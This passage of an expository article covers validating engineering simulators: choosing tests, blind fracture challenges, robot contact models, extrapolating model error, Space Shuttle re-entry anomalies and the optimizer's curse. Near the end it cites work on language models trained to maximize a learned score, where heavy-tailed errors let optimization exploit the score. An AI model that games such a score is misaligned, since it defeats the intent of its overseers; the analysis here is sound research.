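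A handful of tests can establish little by either method. Suppose an engineer picks n conditions at random from the distribution of conditions in which people will use the simulator, and finds the error within tolerance every time. With 95% confidence, the error is then within tolerance in at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of that distribution. Ten successes give a lower bound of only 74%, and raising the bound to 95% takes 59 successes. This average-case bound requires random sampling from the right distribution, which engineers can seldom arrange.

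### Choosing a test that resembles the use

Engineers often cannot reproduce the conditions of use in a laboratory, so they have to choose substitute conditions. In fluid mechanics, they commonly do this by matching the Reynolds number. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues constructed a case in which this leads to the wrong conclusion. Their simulator predicts how high a ball launched straight up will rise, assuming that air resistance is proportional to speed. A finer model with realistic air resistance, plus 5% random noise, stands in for reality.

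The ball of interest weighs 50 g, is 1 cm across and leaves the ground at 100 m/s. The laboratory can launch only balls that weigh 1 to 5 kg and are 5 to 10 cm across. A 2.5 kg ball that is 5 cm across and launched at 20 m/s has the same Reynolds number as the ball of interest, and the simulator's error for it is almost certainly below half a meter. For the ball of interest, the simulated height is about 510 m and the error is between 80 and 110 m. Both balls meet the same air resistance at launch, about 0.22 newtons, but this is 45% of the small ball's weight and less than 1% of the large ball's. The simulator's wrong assumption about air resistance therefore had little effect on the laboratory test.

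Their remedy is to look for a test in which the simulator's output depends on its inputs and parameters in the same way as it does in the conditions of use. Let h be the quantity of interest and ∇h the list of its derivatives with respect to every input and parameter. The influence matrix at condition x is

M(x) = E[∇h ∇hᵀ],

where E now denotes the average over the uncertain parameters. The best test is the condition x, among those the laboratory can produce, that minimizes ‖M(x) − M(x_pred)‖, where x_pred is the condition of use. A similar minimization then selects what to measure and when, in case the quantity of interest itself is out of reach. For the ball, it selects the height at the moment when the simulated ball reaches its peak.

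The search selected a ball of 1 kg and 10 cm, launched at 100 m/s. This ball is the lightest for its diameter that the laboratory has, and 100 m/s is the speed of the intended use. The simulator overestimates the ball's height by 280 to 310 m, an error large enough that nobody would trust the simulator afterward. In a separate example about a pollutant in a river, the best place to release a test substance depended on which stretch of water the quantity of interest was in.

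The chosen test exposed the faulty assumption but did not measure its effect in use, since the error in the test was about three times the error in use. The method also relies on the simulator to determine which inputs matter. If the simulator had omitted air resistance, its derivatives with respect to mass and diameter would have been zero, and the search would have rated a 5 kg ball as highly as a 1 kg one. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee a correct verdict.

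### Blind predictions of breaking steel

Analysts who already know the experimental result may stop adjusting their model once it matches. Blind exercises prevent this by withholding the result until the predictions are submitted. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has run three Fracture Challenges, in which volunteer teams predict how an unfamiliar metal part will tear. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest, with 21 predictions. Seven of these were not fully independent, because they came from groups in a university class that shared some information.

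The part was a small 3D-printed stainless steel bar with holes and a hidden cavity. The teams received the results of 79 tests on simpler bars from the same build and X-ray scans of the part itself. Two laboratories at Sandia pulled 19 of the parts until they broke. The teams had to predict, among other things, the load at four stages of stretching.

| Stretch | Average measured load | Range of the teams' predictions | Teams within 10% of the average |
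|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.9 kN | 7.5 to 9.4 kN | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.2 kN | 4.8 to 9.9 kN | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.2 kN | 0.6 to 9.4 kN | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.5 kN | 0.0 to 9.0 kN | 1 of 20 |

Nearly all the teams' predictions were right while the steel was only stretching. Once it began to tear, some teams predicted that the bar had already broken, and others that it was still carrying more than its real maximum load. The loads measured on the real bars varied much less. At 1.00 mm, the middle 60% of them spanned about 1 kN. Two teams' predictions stayed within the experimental scatter at all four stages, and all 21 teams correctly predicted the path of the crack.

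The teams' own error estimates were little help. Ten teams gave a full range for the load at 1.00 mm, intended to run from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the bars, but only three of these ranges contained the measured average. One team's range was 7.74 to 7.76 kN. Kramer and colleagues noticed that the ranges tended to be right or wrong along with the central prediction. One would expect this if the teams varied their models' inputs but not the models' form.

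The two teams with the best load curves did not necessarily predict the strain at points on the surface well. At one of these points, the cameras measured very slight compression at first, although the bar was under tension and every team had predicted stretching. The strains there were close to the smallest that the cameras could detect, so this mismatch may come as much from measurement error as from errors in the models.

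The earlier challenges showed a similar pattern. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019), an overview of all three, reports that 8 of 14 teams in the second came within 10% of the experimental scatter up to the peak load, with large discrepancies afterwards. In the first, the specimens cracked along two different paths because some holes were slightly outside their machining tolerances, and no team had allowed for that. One team in the second challenge added up the wrong forces. A blind exercise measures the error of the whole prediction process, including such mistakes. This total is larger than the model-form error alone, but it is the relevant error for someone who has to rely on a prediction.

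### Robot simulators and a tossed cube

Robotics simulators have particular trouble with collisions. The forces are large and brief, and computing them in detail would make the simulator too slow, so each program simplifies them differently. Drake treats the contact between two bodies as a stiff, damped spring. MuJoCo softens the contact in a way that guarantees a unique solution at each time step. Bullet treats the bodies as rigid, but its solver may stop before it fully converges.

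Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared all three simulators with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They weighed the cube and measured its friction by tilting the surface until the cube slid, which gave a coefficient of 0.18. Each simulation started from the recorded position and velocity. For each simulator, they searched for the values of friction, stiffness and damping that minimized the average squared error over all the tosses.

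| Simulator | Average position error, as a share of the cube's width | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The programs were fitted to the same tosses on which they were judged, so these are not blind predictions. But with only three adjustable numbers and 550 tosses, fitting cannot have made the programs look much more accurate than they would be on new tosses of the same kind. Shorter time steps did not improve the predictions. Most of the remaining error is therefore probably model-form error, if the best parameters are defined by least squares. A drawback of this definition is that the best parameters can differ from the physical ones. The same cube and table have three different "best" friction coefficients, none equal to the measured one,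 because the friction setting in each program also compensates for faults elsewhere in the contact model.

The errors vary widely from toss to toss. For Drake and Bullet, the standard deviation of the rotation error is about 20°, larger than the average error. On most tosses the simulated cube bounced a little less than the real one, which had little effect on its position. Occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces.

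Acosta and colleagues also used Drake and MuJoCo to simulate 22 jump landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They compared only the 50 milliseconds around the impact, so that errors in modeling the robot's springs and joints would have little time to build up. Both programs closely reproduced the body's vertical motion. They did badly when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, whatever the contact settings, and made the body twist more than it really did. A likely reason is that both programs let the foot touch the ground only at points, which cannot resist twisting as a patch of rubber can.

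All three simulators predicted several of the cube tosses poorly. Many of these tosses involved a scraping impact on an edge or corner, but Acosta and colleagues could not find any property that separated them from the tosses that the simulators predicted well.

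## How far beyond the tested conditions can a measured error be carried?

Comparing a simulator's prediction with an experiment gives the error at the conditions tested. Engineers often need to know the error at conditions they cannot reproduce, such as a flight speed beyond the range of any wind tunnel. The simulator can predict what happens at those conditions, but engineers have to extrapolate the measured error to judge how far to trust the prediction.

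One approach is to fit a curve to the measured errors and extend it. Another is to treat the error as an unknown random function and use the measurements to constrain it. A third is to attach the uncertainty to the doubtful assumption in the simulator's equations and propagate it through them to the new condition. All three rely on something staying the same outside the validation domain, and they differ mainly in what that is.

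### A line through three errors

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, work through an example of a wind tunnel whose nozzle accelerates air to about eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 K it can condense, which spoils the flow and may damage the models in the tunnel. The quantity of interest is the temperature at the start of the test section, where the models stand. The simulator treats the air as frictionless and predicts 85.3 K.

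Roy and Oberkampf want 95% confidence that the temperature will stay above 80 K when the tunnel runs at a supply pressure of 20 MPa, but they have tests only at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. They also used synthetic measurements, which they produced by adding an assumed bias and random errors to the simulator's output. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation but provides no evidence that the answer would be right for a real tunnel.

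Two of the simulator's inputs are uncertain. The supply temperature varies from run to run, with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the test section depends on the boundary layer, a layer of slow air along the wall that narrows the stream. The radius is 0.14 m if the flow in this layer is laminar (smooth) and 0.13 m if it is turbulent. At 20 MPa, nobody knows whether the flow is laminar or turbulent, or whether it changes from one to the other partway along.

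Roy and Oberkampf give the supply temperature a probability distribution because it varies. The radius has a fixed but unknown value, so they give it only an interval and assign no probabilities within it. They pick ten radii from the interval and run the simulator with 100 random supply temperatures for each one. Each radius yields a curve showing the probability that the test section is colder than a given temperature. The region between the outermost curves is a probability box, or p-box, which Ferson and colleagues developed. It gives a range for the probability that the test section is colder than a limit such as 80 K.

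The cold edge of this box comes from laminar flow. A turbulent layer leaves the air less room to expand, so the standard nozzle formula gives about 91 K. Even at the cold edge, variation in supply temperature alone produces only about a 3% chance of a temperature below 80 K.

Next comes the model-form error. At each tested pressure, Roy and Oberkampf compare the measured and simulated distributions using the area validation metric, and find mismatches of 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K. They fit a straight line,

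d = 3.518 − 0.0608p,

where d is the mismatch in kelvins and p the pressure in MPa. At 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K. Around this they put a prediction interval, which should contain the mismatch in a new experiment with 95% confidence. Its half-width is

t · s · √(1 + 1/N + (p − p̄)² / Σ(p_i − p̄)²).

Here N = 3 is the number of tests, p̄ is their average pressure, s = 0.024 K measures how far the points lie from the line, and t = 12.71 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The multiplier is large because a line has two fitted parameters, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. The last term under the root grows as the pressure moves away from p̄. At 20 MPa it is 8.4, compared with 1.3 for the other two terms combined, and the half-width is 0.97 K.

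Roy and Oberkampf take the upper end of the interval, 2.30 + 0.97 = 3.27 K, and widen the p-box by that much on both sides. They add another 0.86 K for numerical error, which they estimated by comparing solutions on three meshes. They read the widened box as allowing up to a 25% chance of a temperature below 80 K, though putting the same figures into the normal distribution gives about a third. They conclude that the operators should raise the supply temperature. Most of the increase from 3% comes from the allowance for model-form error, so the decision depends on whether 3.27 K is large enough.

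The simulator's error may not follow the same line at 20 MPa, because the boundary layer is laminar at 7, 10 and 12 MPa but may be turbulent at 20 MPa. The interval for the radius covers the narrower stream that turbulence would produce, but turbulence may also change the simulator's error, and three laminar tests contain no information about that. The prediction interval widens with distance from the tested pressures only because small errors in the slope of the line matter more further out. The interval is valid only if the errors at 20 MPa still follow the same line, with the same scatter. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would widen it but would not account for a different kind of flow.

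The interval also looks too narrow for the data. The ten synthetic temperatures at 10 MPa have a standard deviation of 2.2 K, so their average, and the mismatch calculated from it, are uncertain by about 0.7 K. If the other two mismatches are about as uncertain, the line's value at 20 MPa has a standard error of about 2 K. The half-width of 0.97 K is much smaller because the formula calculates it from the points' scatter about the line, and the three points happen to lie almost exactly on the line.

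The slope is no more reliable. The fitted mismatch shrinks as pressure rises and would reach zero at about 58 MPa, where nobody would expect the simulator to be perfect. For such cases, Roy and Oberkampf's rule sets any negative fitted value to zero and still adds the half-width, which would be about 4.2 K at that pressure. This prevents an absurd result but provides no evidence about the error.

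The area metric also discards the direction of the error. At 10 MPa the measurements average 82.4 K, about 3 K colder than the simulation. Condensation is a danger only on the cold side, but the method widens the box equally on both sides. Roy and Oberkampf do this deliberately. They object to the usual practice of adjusting the simulator until it matches the tests, because it hides the size of the mismatch from decision-makers.

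### Kennedy and O'Hagan's random function

Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, do adjust the simulator, but they estimate its discrepancy at the same time. They illustrated the method with data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk, in Russia. In its basic form, a measurement z_i at condition x_i is

z_i = f(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i,

where ε_i is the measurement noise. For the prior on δ, the usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the values of the function at any set of conditions have a joint normal distribution. A common version has mean zero and covariance

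Cov[δ(x), δ(x′)] = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²).

The number σ sets the likely size of the discrepancy δ, and the correlation length ℓ sets how far apart two conditions must be before the error at one is of little use for estimating the error at the other. The analyst uses Bayes' theorem to update θ and δ together, then makes a prediction by adding the estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output, with an uncertainty that reflects both.

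The data largely determine the estimate of δ between closely spaced tests, but their influence fades quickly outside the tested range. Suppose the analyst knows that the discrepancy is exactly d at one condition and wants to estimate it a distance h away. The estimate is ρd with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), where ρ = exp(−h²/2ℓ²) and ℓ is the correlation length. ρ is 0.61 at one correlation length, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. Beyond that, the estimate is practically the prior, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ.

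Returning to the prior is more cautious than extending a line, because the interval widens as the data lose influence. But it widens only to the width set by σ, which the analyst either assumed or estimated from errors inside the tested range. The method's split of the mismatch between θ and δ, which the data do not determine, also begins to matter outside that range, because the share assigned to θ keeps growing with x while the share assigned to δ shrinks to zero.

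For O'Hagan's machine, described earlier, the simulator's output at effort x is βx and the true output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Suppose the tests cover efforts from 0.1 to 4 and someone wants to know the output at an effort of 10, where the true value is 4.33. Here are two ways to divide the same data between β and δ.

| β | Largest discrepancy in the tested range | Simulator's output at x = 10 | Discrepancy required at x = 10 |
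|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (the true rate at low effort) | 0.43 | 6.50 | −2.17 |
| 0.565 (the least-squares fit) | 0.09 | 5.65 | −1.32 |

Both rows fit the measurements equally well, a problem statisticians call a lack of identifiability, so the choice between them depends on the prior. A prior that favors small discrepancies favors β = 0.565, since δ then never exceeds 0.09 in the tests. With σ = 0.1 and a correlation length of 2, the prediction at x = 10 is about 5.65 ± 0.2. It is too high by 1.32, more than six times the stated margin.

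A better prior would help. An engineer might know that friction takes a negligible share of very small efforts and a growing share of larger ones. Then δ and its slope are both zero at x = 0, which forces β to be 0.65. If she also assumes that the loss grows with the square of the effort, and scales it up from its value at x = 4, she predicts 3.79 at x = 10. That is still off by 0.54, but much closer than either simulator output in the table. The measurements are the same in every case, so the improvement comes from her knowledge of friction.

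Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, therefore consider a statistical correction to the output useful mainly for interpolation. They also point out that, even within the tested range, the quantity of interest may be impossible to measure, such as a temperature deep inside a component where no sensor fits. A correction fitted to surface temperatures defines only what to add to surface temperatures, so analysts cannot use it to correct the temperature inside. Roy and Oberkampf note that the nozzle method also does not apply when the measured quantity differs from the quantity of interest.

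### Putting the uncertainty inside the equations

Many physical simulators combine laws that are undisputed in the intended use with approximations that people have good reason to doubt. A simulator of fluid flow, for example, combines the conservation of mass, momentum and energy with an approximate formula for turbulence. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) call these approximations embedded models and propose putting the discrepancy in them, because that is where the error arises.

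Let u be the state of the system and r the conditions, such as its shape and the loads on it. The trusted law needs a further quantity τ that it does not supply itself, for example the stress in a material at a given strain. The whole model is

R(u, τ; r) = 0, y = Y(u, τ; r), q = Q(u, τ; r),

where R is the trusted law, y is what the experimenters can measure and q is the quantity of interest. The simulator replaces τ with an approximate formula τ_m(u; θ). Oliver and colleagues replace it with τ_m(u; θ) + ε(u; α), where ε is a random term whose size and shape depend on further parameters α. They fit θ and α to measurements of y, then use the same ε in the equations for q.

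When the uncertainty is in τ, the trusted law converts it into uncertainty about u, and therefore about everything that depends on u, including quantities that nobody has measured. A conservation law can do this because it holds in both the experiment and the new conditions. The argument fails if the law might not hold in the new conditions. Under Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach, y and q would each need their own discrepancy function, and there would be no data for q's.

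An embedded model may also depend on fewer variables than the system around it. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building. Its design and loads may be unlike anything engineers have tested, but the formula relating stress to strain depends on local conditions such as strain and temperature. If the strains throughout the building stay within the range of laboratory tests on the material, the prediction is an extrapolation for the building but not for the formula. Engineers can check whether the simulated strains stay within that range, but the check is weakest where those strains are badly wrong.

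Oliver and colleagues tested their proposal on a mass attached to a spring and a damper. Newton's second law, m x″ = f_s + f_d, is the trusted part. The embedded models are a spring force f_s = −kx and a damping force f_d = −cx′, with constant k and c. As a stand-in for reality, they simulated a system whose damper contains a fluid that warms up, so that c changes over time. The data are positions at nine moments, for masses of 1 and 2 units. The quantity of interest is the maximum velocity of a mass of 5 units, so both the mass and the type of measurement differ from those in the data.

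Oliver and colleagues compared what analysts could conclude with different amounts of knowledge. Analysts who trust the damper formula would fit k and c to the data for the mass of 1 and obtain very narrow ranges around k = 2.95, close to the true 3, and c = 0.8. But some of the measurements used to fit the model would be almost impossible under it, with a plausibility of about one in a million on a scale similar to a p-value. Although the errors are small compared with the motion, Oliver and colleagues reject the model for extrapolation because nothing in it accounts for these errors or indicates how large they would be for a heavier mass.

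Suppose instead that the analysts suspect the damper formula but don't know why it fails. They can let c vary at random, with enough spread to cover the data. But they have no reason to expect the same spread to be enough at a mass of 5, and Oliver and colleagues conclude that the analysts cannot extrapolate with confidence.

The situation changes if someone has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid temperature should stay more constant and c should vary less. A spread fitted at a mass of 1 would then be wider than necessary at a mass of 5, making the prediction conservative. The spread fitted at a mass of 1 covered all the measurements at a mass of 2, which were not used in the fit. When Oliver and colleagues fitted the model separately to the heavier mass, the standard deviation of c fell from 0.041 to 0.023, consistent with this hypothesis.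 The true maximum velocity at a mass of 5 was well within the model's high-probability range.

The same equations and measurements thus support a prediction in one case but not in the other, and the difference depends on how the damper behaves when warm. The argument also works in only one direction, because at a mass of 0.5 the damper would heat up more and the spread fitted at a mass of 1 could be too narrow. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, the "unknown unknowns". Their checks cannot reveal a real force that is missing from the equations and has no noticeable effect in the tests.

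Portone and colleagues show with a simpler example what happens when analysts leave out uncertainty about the model's form. The true relationship is y = 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³), but the analyst assumes a straight line and fits it to 100 measurements between x = 0 and x = 2, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The best line is roughly 0.77 + 1.56x. At x = 2 it is 0.3 too low, six times the noise standard deviation. At x = 4 it gives 7.0, while the true value is 13. The usual Bayesian calculation puts a 95% interval of only about ±0.1 around the 7.0, because it assumes the relationship is a line and accounts only for uncertainty in the slope and intercept.

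Their remedy adds a term c₂x^α to the line and gives c₂ and α probability distributions whose centers and spreads the data help to determine. Estimating a spread, instead of a single best value, is meant to stop the uncertainty from vanishing as data accumulate. The resulting 95% interval covers the measurements. However, the missing term is the sum of two powers of x, which a single power cannot equal, and the difference matters more outside the tests. The curve 0.2x^2.5 stays within 0.07 of the missing term up to x = 2 but is 1.6 too low at x = 4. An error of 1.6 is much smaller than one of 6, but whether the interval covers it depends on how much spread the analyst allowed.

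Portone and colleagues point out that analysts can build such terms from what they know about the physics, before they have any data. They can then calculate what fraction of the variance in a prediction comes from each doubtful assumption. If an assumption contributes most of the variance at the conditions of use but almost none in the validation tests, good results in those tests are weak evidence for the prediction.

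### A comparison on a wing section

Few studies have compared ways of extrapolating an error in a case where the right answer is known. *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019), from Virginia Tech, did so with thin airfoil theory, a simple model that calculates the lift on a wing section by treating it as a thin curve in frictionless air. A detailed simulation of the flow around a wing section with several elements replaced experiments. The study examined the lift and the moment that tends to rotate the section, at various angles of the wing and its flap.

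The study compared four methods by how tightly each enclosed the true value, both at the tested conditions and at others. The methods were the area metric, a modified area metric that uses confidence intervals to allow for small samples, the V&V 20 procedure, and Bayesian updating of a discrepancy term. The modified area metric generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large. The Bayesian method did best when data were plentiful and covered the application domain.

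We would expect this pattern from how the methods work. A random function with many nearby measurements can follow the error closely and correct for it, which makes tight intervals possible. Far from the data, it relies mostly on its prior, and a method that only widens the interval, without correcting the prediction, risks less. However, the ranking comes from a single kind of wing section, and the "true" values came from a simulation, so physics missing from both models could not count against any of the methods.

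### The Space Shuttle's first re-entry

The Space Shuttle's first orbital flight, in April 1981, tested engineers' aerodynamic predictions against reality. The flight carried a crew, so the engineers could not approach re-entry gradually through increasingly demanding test flights, as they would with a new aircraft. They had to predict the aerodynamic forces in advance and state how wrong the predictions might be. *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, by Young, Underwood and colleagues, describes how the engineers did this.

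The predictions drew on more than 27,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests. Engineers compiled the results in a data book, which supplied the forces for their flight simulators. They set two kinds of error allowance. A "tolerance" was the smallest error they could expect, based on how much the results differed when they repeated a test with a different model, tunnel or team. A "variation" was a reasonable estimate of the largest possible difference between prediction and flight.

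A team of specialists set the variations by examining how far earlier aircraft of similar shape had departed in flight from wind-tunnel predictions. For the pitching moment, the tendency of the nose to rise or fall, these records covered only speeds below Mach 3, three times the speed of sound. The Shuttle would re-enter at over Mach 20. Where they had no flight data, the engineers usually took the tolerance, which measured the disagreement between wind tunnels, and multiplied it by 1.5 to estimate the disagreement between wind tunnels and flight. However, an effect that was absent from every tunnel would not show up in the tolerance.

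The Shuttle's engineers knew that at very high speeds air becomes so hot that its molecules break apart, and the gas no longer behaves as it does in a wind tunnel. They studied these "real-gas" effects in 1974, but their computer programs could not handle the Shuttle's full shape. They did not trust the results enough to correct the predictions, so they widened the variations for the pitching moment instead.

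The pitch trim in flight agreed with the predictions between Mach 3 and Mach 10, but not above Mach 10. There, the center of pressure, the point where the total aerodynamic force acts, was further forward than predicted by up to 0.7% of the vehicle's length, or about 23 cm on a 33 m body. Young and colleagues describe this as "well outside variations".

The Shuttle balanced itself in pitch mainly with the body flap, a panel at the rear beneath the engines. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, report that the flap had to move twice as far as expected. Near Mach 24 it stood at about 16°, so the expected angle was about 8°. The pitching moment, expressed as a dimensionless coefficient, was about 0.03 higher than predicted. In one set of repeated tunnel tests at much lower speeds, the highest and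 lowest results had differed by about 0.006. The flap compensated for the extra moment, and the Shuttle landed safely.

Brauckmann and colleagues traced the cause with new tunnel tests and flow simulations. As air passes through the shock wave in front of the vehicle, its molecules break apart and its ratio of specific heats falls from 1.4 to about 1.14 near the surface. This ratio governs how a gas's pressure changes as it expands, and the lower value reduces the pressure on the last fifth of the Shuttle's underside, so the tail receives less lift and the nose rises. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* reaches the same conclusion and notes that the ground facilities, which used air, did not reproduce the effect.

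Brauckmann and colleagues then tested in carbon tetrafluoride, whose ratio of specific heats in the flow around the model is about 1.15, close to the value in flight. At Mach 6, changing from air to this gas raised the pitching-moment coefficient by 0.027 to 0.029, nearly the whole discrepancy. In a helium tunnel they could closely match the flight Mach and Reynolds numbers, but helium's ratio is 1.67, and the model's nose tended to pitch down compared with the flight. The carbon tetrafluoride test was therefore a better guide to flight than the helium test, even at a quarter of the flight Mach number, because it matched the variable that caused the error.

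A curve fitted to the trim errors up to Mach 10 would not have predicted the anomaly, just as a line through three laminar tests would not predict the effects of turbulence. Oliver and colleagues' remedy suits this case better because the behavior of the gas is an assumption within the flow equations, and the conservation laws still hold when molecules break apart. Using the remedy would have required a good estimate of how hot air behaves and a program that could apply that estimate to the Shuttle's shape. Young and colleagues report that flow programs unavailable during the Shuttle's development later accounted for the discrepancy.

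The Shuttle engineers also had trouble between tested conditions. In January 1980, a little over a year before the first flight, a research test at Mach 6 showed that the vehicle's directional stability differed greatly from the value in the data book. Earlier tests had turned the model sideways to the flow by at least 1°, and mostly by 2°, and engineers had assumed that the forces changed in proportion to the angle. In some cases this was true only over a range of half a degree. Simulations with the new data showed that the vehicle could go out of control in a banking maneuver near Mach 6 if other errors added to the problem, so the engineers changed the flight's trajectory to avoid that maneuver.

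Most of the other predictions held up. Young and colleagues judge that the Shuttle's stability and control were generally better predicted than those of most other aircraft. Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe how engineers used the allowances in designing the control system, and consider the approach suitable for other programs with little time or money for testing.

The other large surprise came from the small thrusters that steer the Shuttle in very thin air. During the first banking maneuver of the re-entry, the vehicle swung sideways by up to 4°, much further than the simulations had predicted. The thrusters' exhaust disturbs the surrounding air, which makes the vehicle roll, and the engineers had overestimated this effect. After four flights they had measured the error but still did not know which property of the exhaust a wind-tunnel test must match to reproduce the effect.

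## What happens to an error bound when an optimizer chooses the state?

The engineers who extrapolated an error to a supply pressure of 20 MPa, or to re-entry above Mach 20, knew in advance which condition they cared about, and it did not depend on their simulator's predictions. But when a computer searches a simulator for the best wing shape or the best way for a robot to walk, the simulated scores determine which conditions it selects. It is therefore more likely to select a condition where the simulator is too favorable, and the errors at the selected conditions can be much larger than those a tester would find.

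### Random draws, an optimizer and an adversary

Suppose an engineer has shown that a simulator's absolute error in some score averages at most ε under a distribution P of conditions. This average-case bound holds for anyone whose later conditions also come from P. A weather forecaster is in that position because her forecast doesn't affect the weather.

Suppose an optimizer, which uses only the simulated score, draws n candidates from P and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected candidate's error cannot exceed the sum of all n candidates' errors, so its mean is at most nε. This bound is valid but weak, since with 1,000 candidates it allows a mean error of 1,000ε. A gradient search moves step by step toward higher scores instead of sampling from P, so it can reach states that almost never occur under P, where the average-case bound sets no useful limit.

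An adversary looks for the condition where the simulator and reality disagree most, regardless of the score. It needs information about reality, from experiments or a finer model, while an optimizer needs only the simulator. A uniform bound limits the error an adversary can find, unlike an average-case bound. The tightest uniform bound on a set S is the largest error a perfect adversary could find in S.

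A uniform bound also limits the loss from optimizing in the simulator, as long as the optimizer stays inside S. If every simulated score is within ε of the true one, the simulator overestimates the optimizer's choice by at most ε and underestimates the best option by at most ε, so the true score of the choice is at most 2ε worse than that of the best option. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this argument to bound the loss from training a policy in an inaccurate model.

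### The pendulum with a score to maximize

Suppose someone wants the pendulum to make wide, quick swings and scores each amplitude by dividing it by the period. If the score is measured in degrees per small-angle period T₀, the simulated score equals the amplitude in degrees, because the simulated period is always T₀. The true score is lower because the true period is longer.

| Amplitude | Simulated score | True score |
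|---|---|---|
| 45° | 45 | 43 |
| 90° | 90 | 76 |
| 130° | 130 | 88 |
| 150° | 150 | 85 |
| 170° | 170 | 70 |
| 179° | 179 | 46 |

The simulated score rises up to 180°, while the true score peaks near 130° and then falls. An optimizer that can choose any amplitude up to 179° selects 179°. Its true score there is 46, about half the maximum and no better than at 48°. Tests up to 20° would not reveal this problem, because both scores rise steadily in that range.

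An adversary looking for the largest error in the period would also choose 179°. If the score changes because the owner wants a steady clock that swings as little as possible, the optimizer selects very small amplitudes, where the simulator is almost exact, while the adversary still selects 179°. An optimizer does harm only where the simulator's error makes the score look better than it should, and an engineer who knows which physics the simulator omits can sometimes predict where that will be.

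### The optimizer's curse

The pendulum simulator always errs in the same direction. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that picking the option with the highest estimate produces overestimates even when a simulator has no such bias. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average, because the analyst picks the option with the most favorable error.

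The overestimate grows with the number of options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the average of the largest of n normal errors, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for n up to 100 million:

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

If errors are normal, even a very large search inflates the estimate for the apparent best option by only a few standard deviations. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an inflation of about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options and 2.5 with 100. The formula gives 3.2 for 1,000 options and 5.7 for 100 million.

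When all the options are equally good, the analyst is disappointed but loses nothing by her choice. Real options differ, and the overestimate shrinks as the differences grow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The average overestimate is 0.54 when the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error and 0.07 when it equals three. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.00, owing to an error in its own simulation.)

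Selecting from many options can still bring a large improvement. If true values and errors are independent, normal and equally spread out, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. With 100 options, the winner looks 3.5 standard deviations (of the true values) better than average, and 1.8 of that is real.

Assuming that errors are independent across designs is a strong assumption for a simulator, since similar designs have similar errors. An error that all the designs share makes the predicted score wrong but doesn't affect which design the optimizer picks. The optimizer's curse comes from the part of the error that varies between designs. If that part changes slowly from one design to the next, searching 1,000 neighboring designs is more like searching a few independent ones.

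### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors do relatively little harm because very large ones are rare. Suppose instead that a simulator is exact for 999 designs in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by 10 standard deviations of true quality. The mean error is only 0.01 standard deviations, and an engineer who tested 59 designs at random would have a 94% chance of finding no error. If true quality has a standard normal distribution, the winner of a search turns out as follows.

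| Designs searched | Winner's average quality with an exact simulator | Winner's average quality with this simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Once the search is large enough to include an overrated design, the optimizer picks that design regardless of its actual quality, so searching 10,000 designs gives no better result than searching 10.

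In this example the error has a ceiling of 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit when there is no ceiling. They write about training language models to maximize a learned score, but their theorems apply to any score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They call X heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When X is heavy-tailed and V + X is extremely large, the cause is almost always a huge X rather than a moderately large X together with a moderately large V.

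They represent strong optimization by considering only options whose score is at least t and letting t grow. Suppose that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X meets a slightly stricter version of the heavy-tail condition, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. Then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

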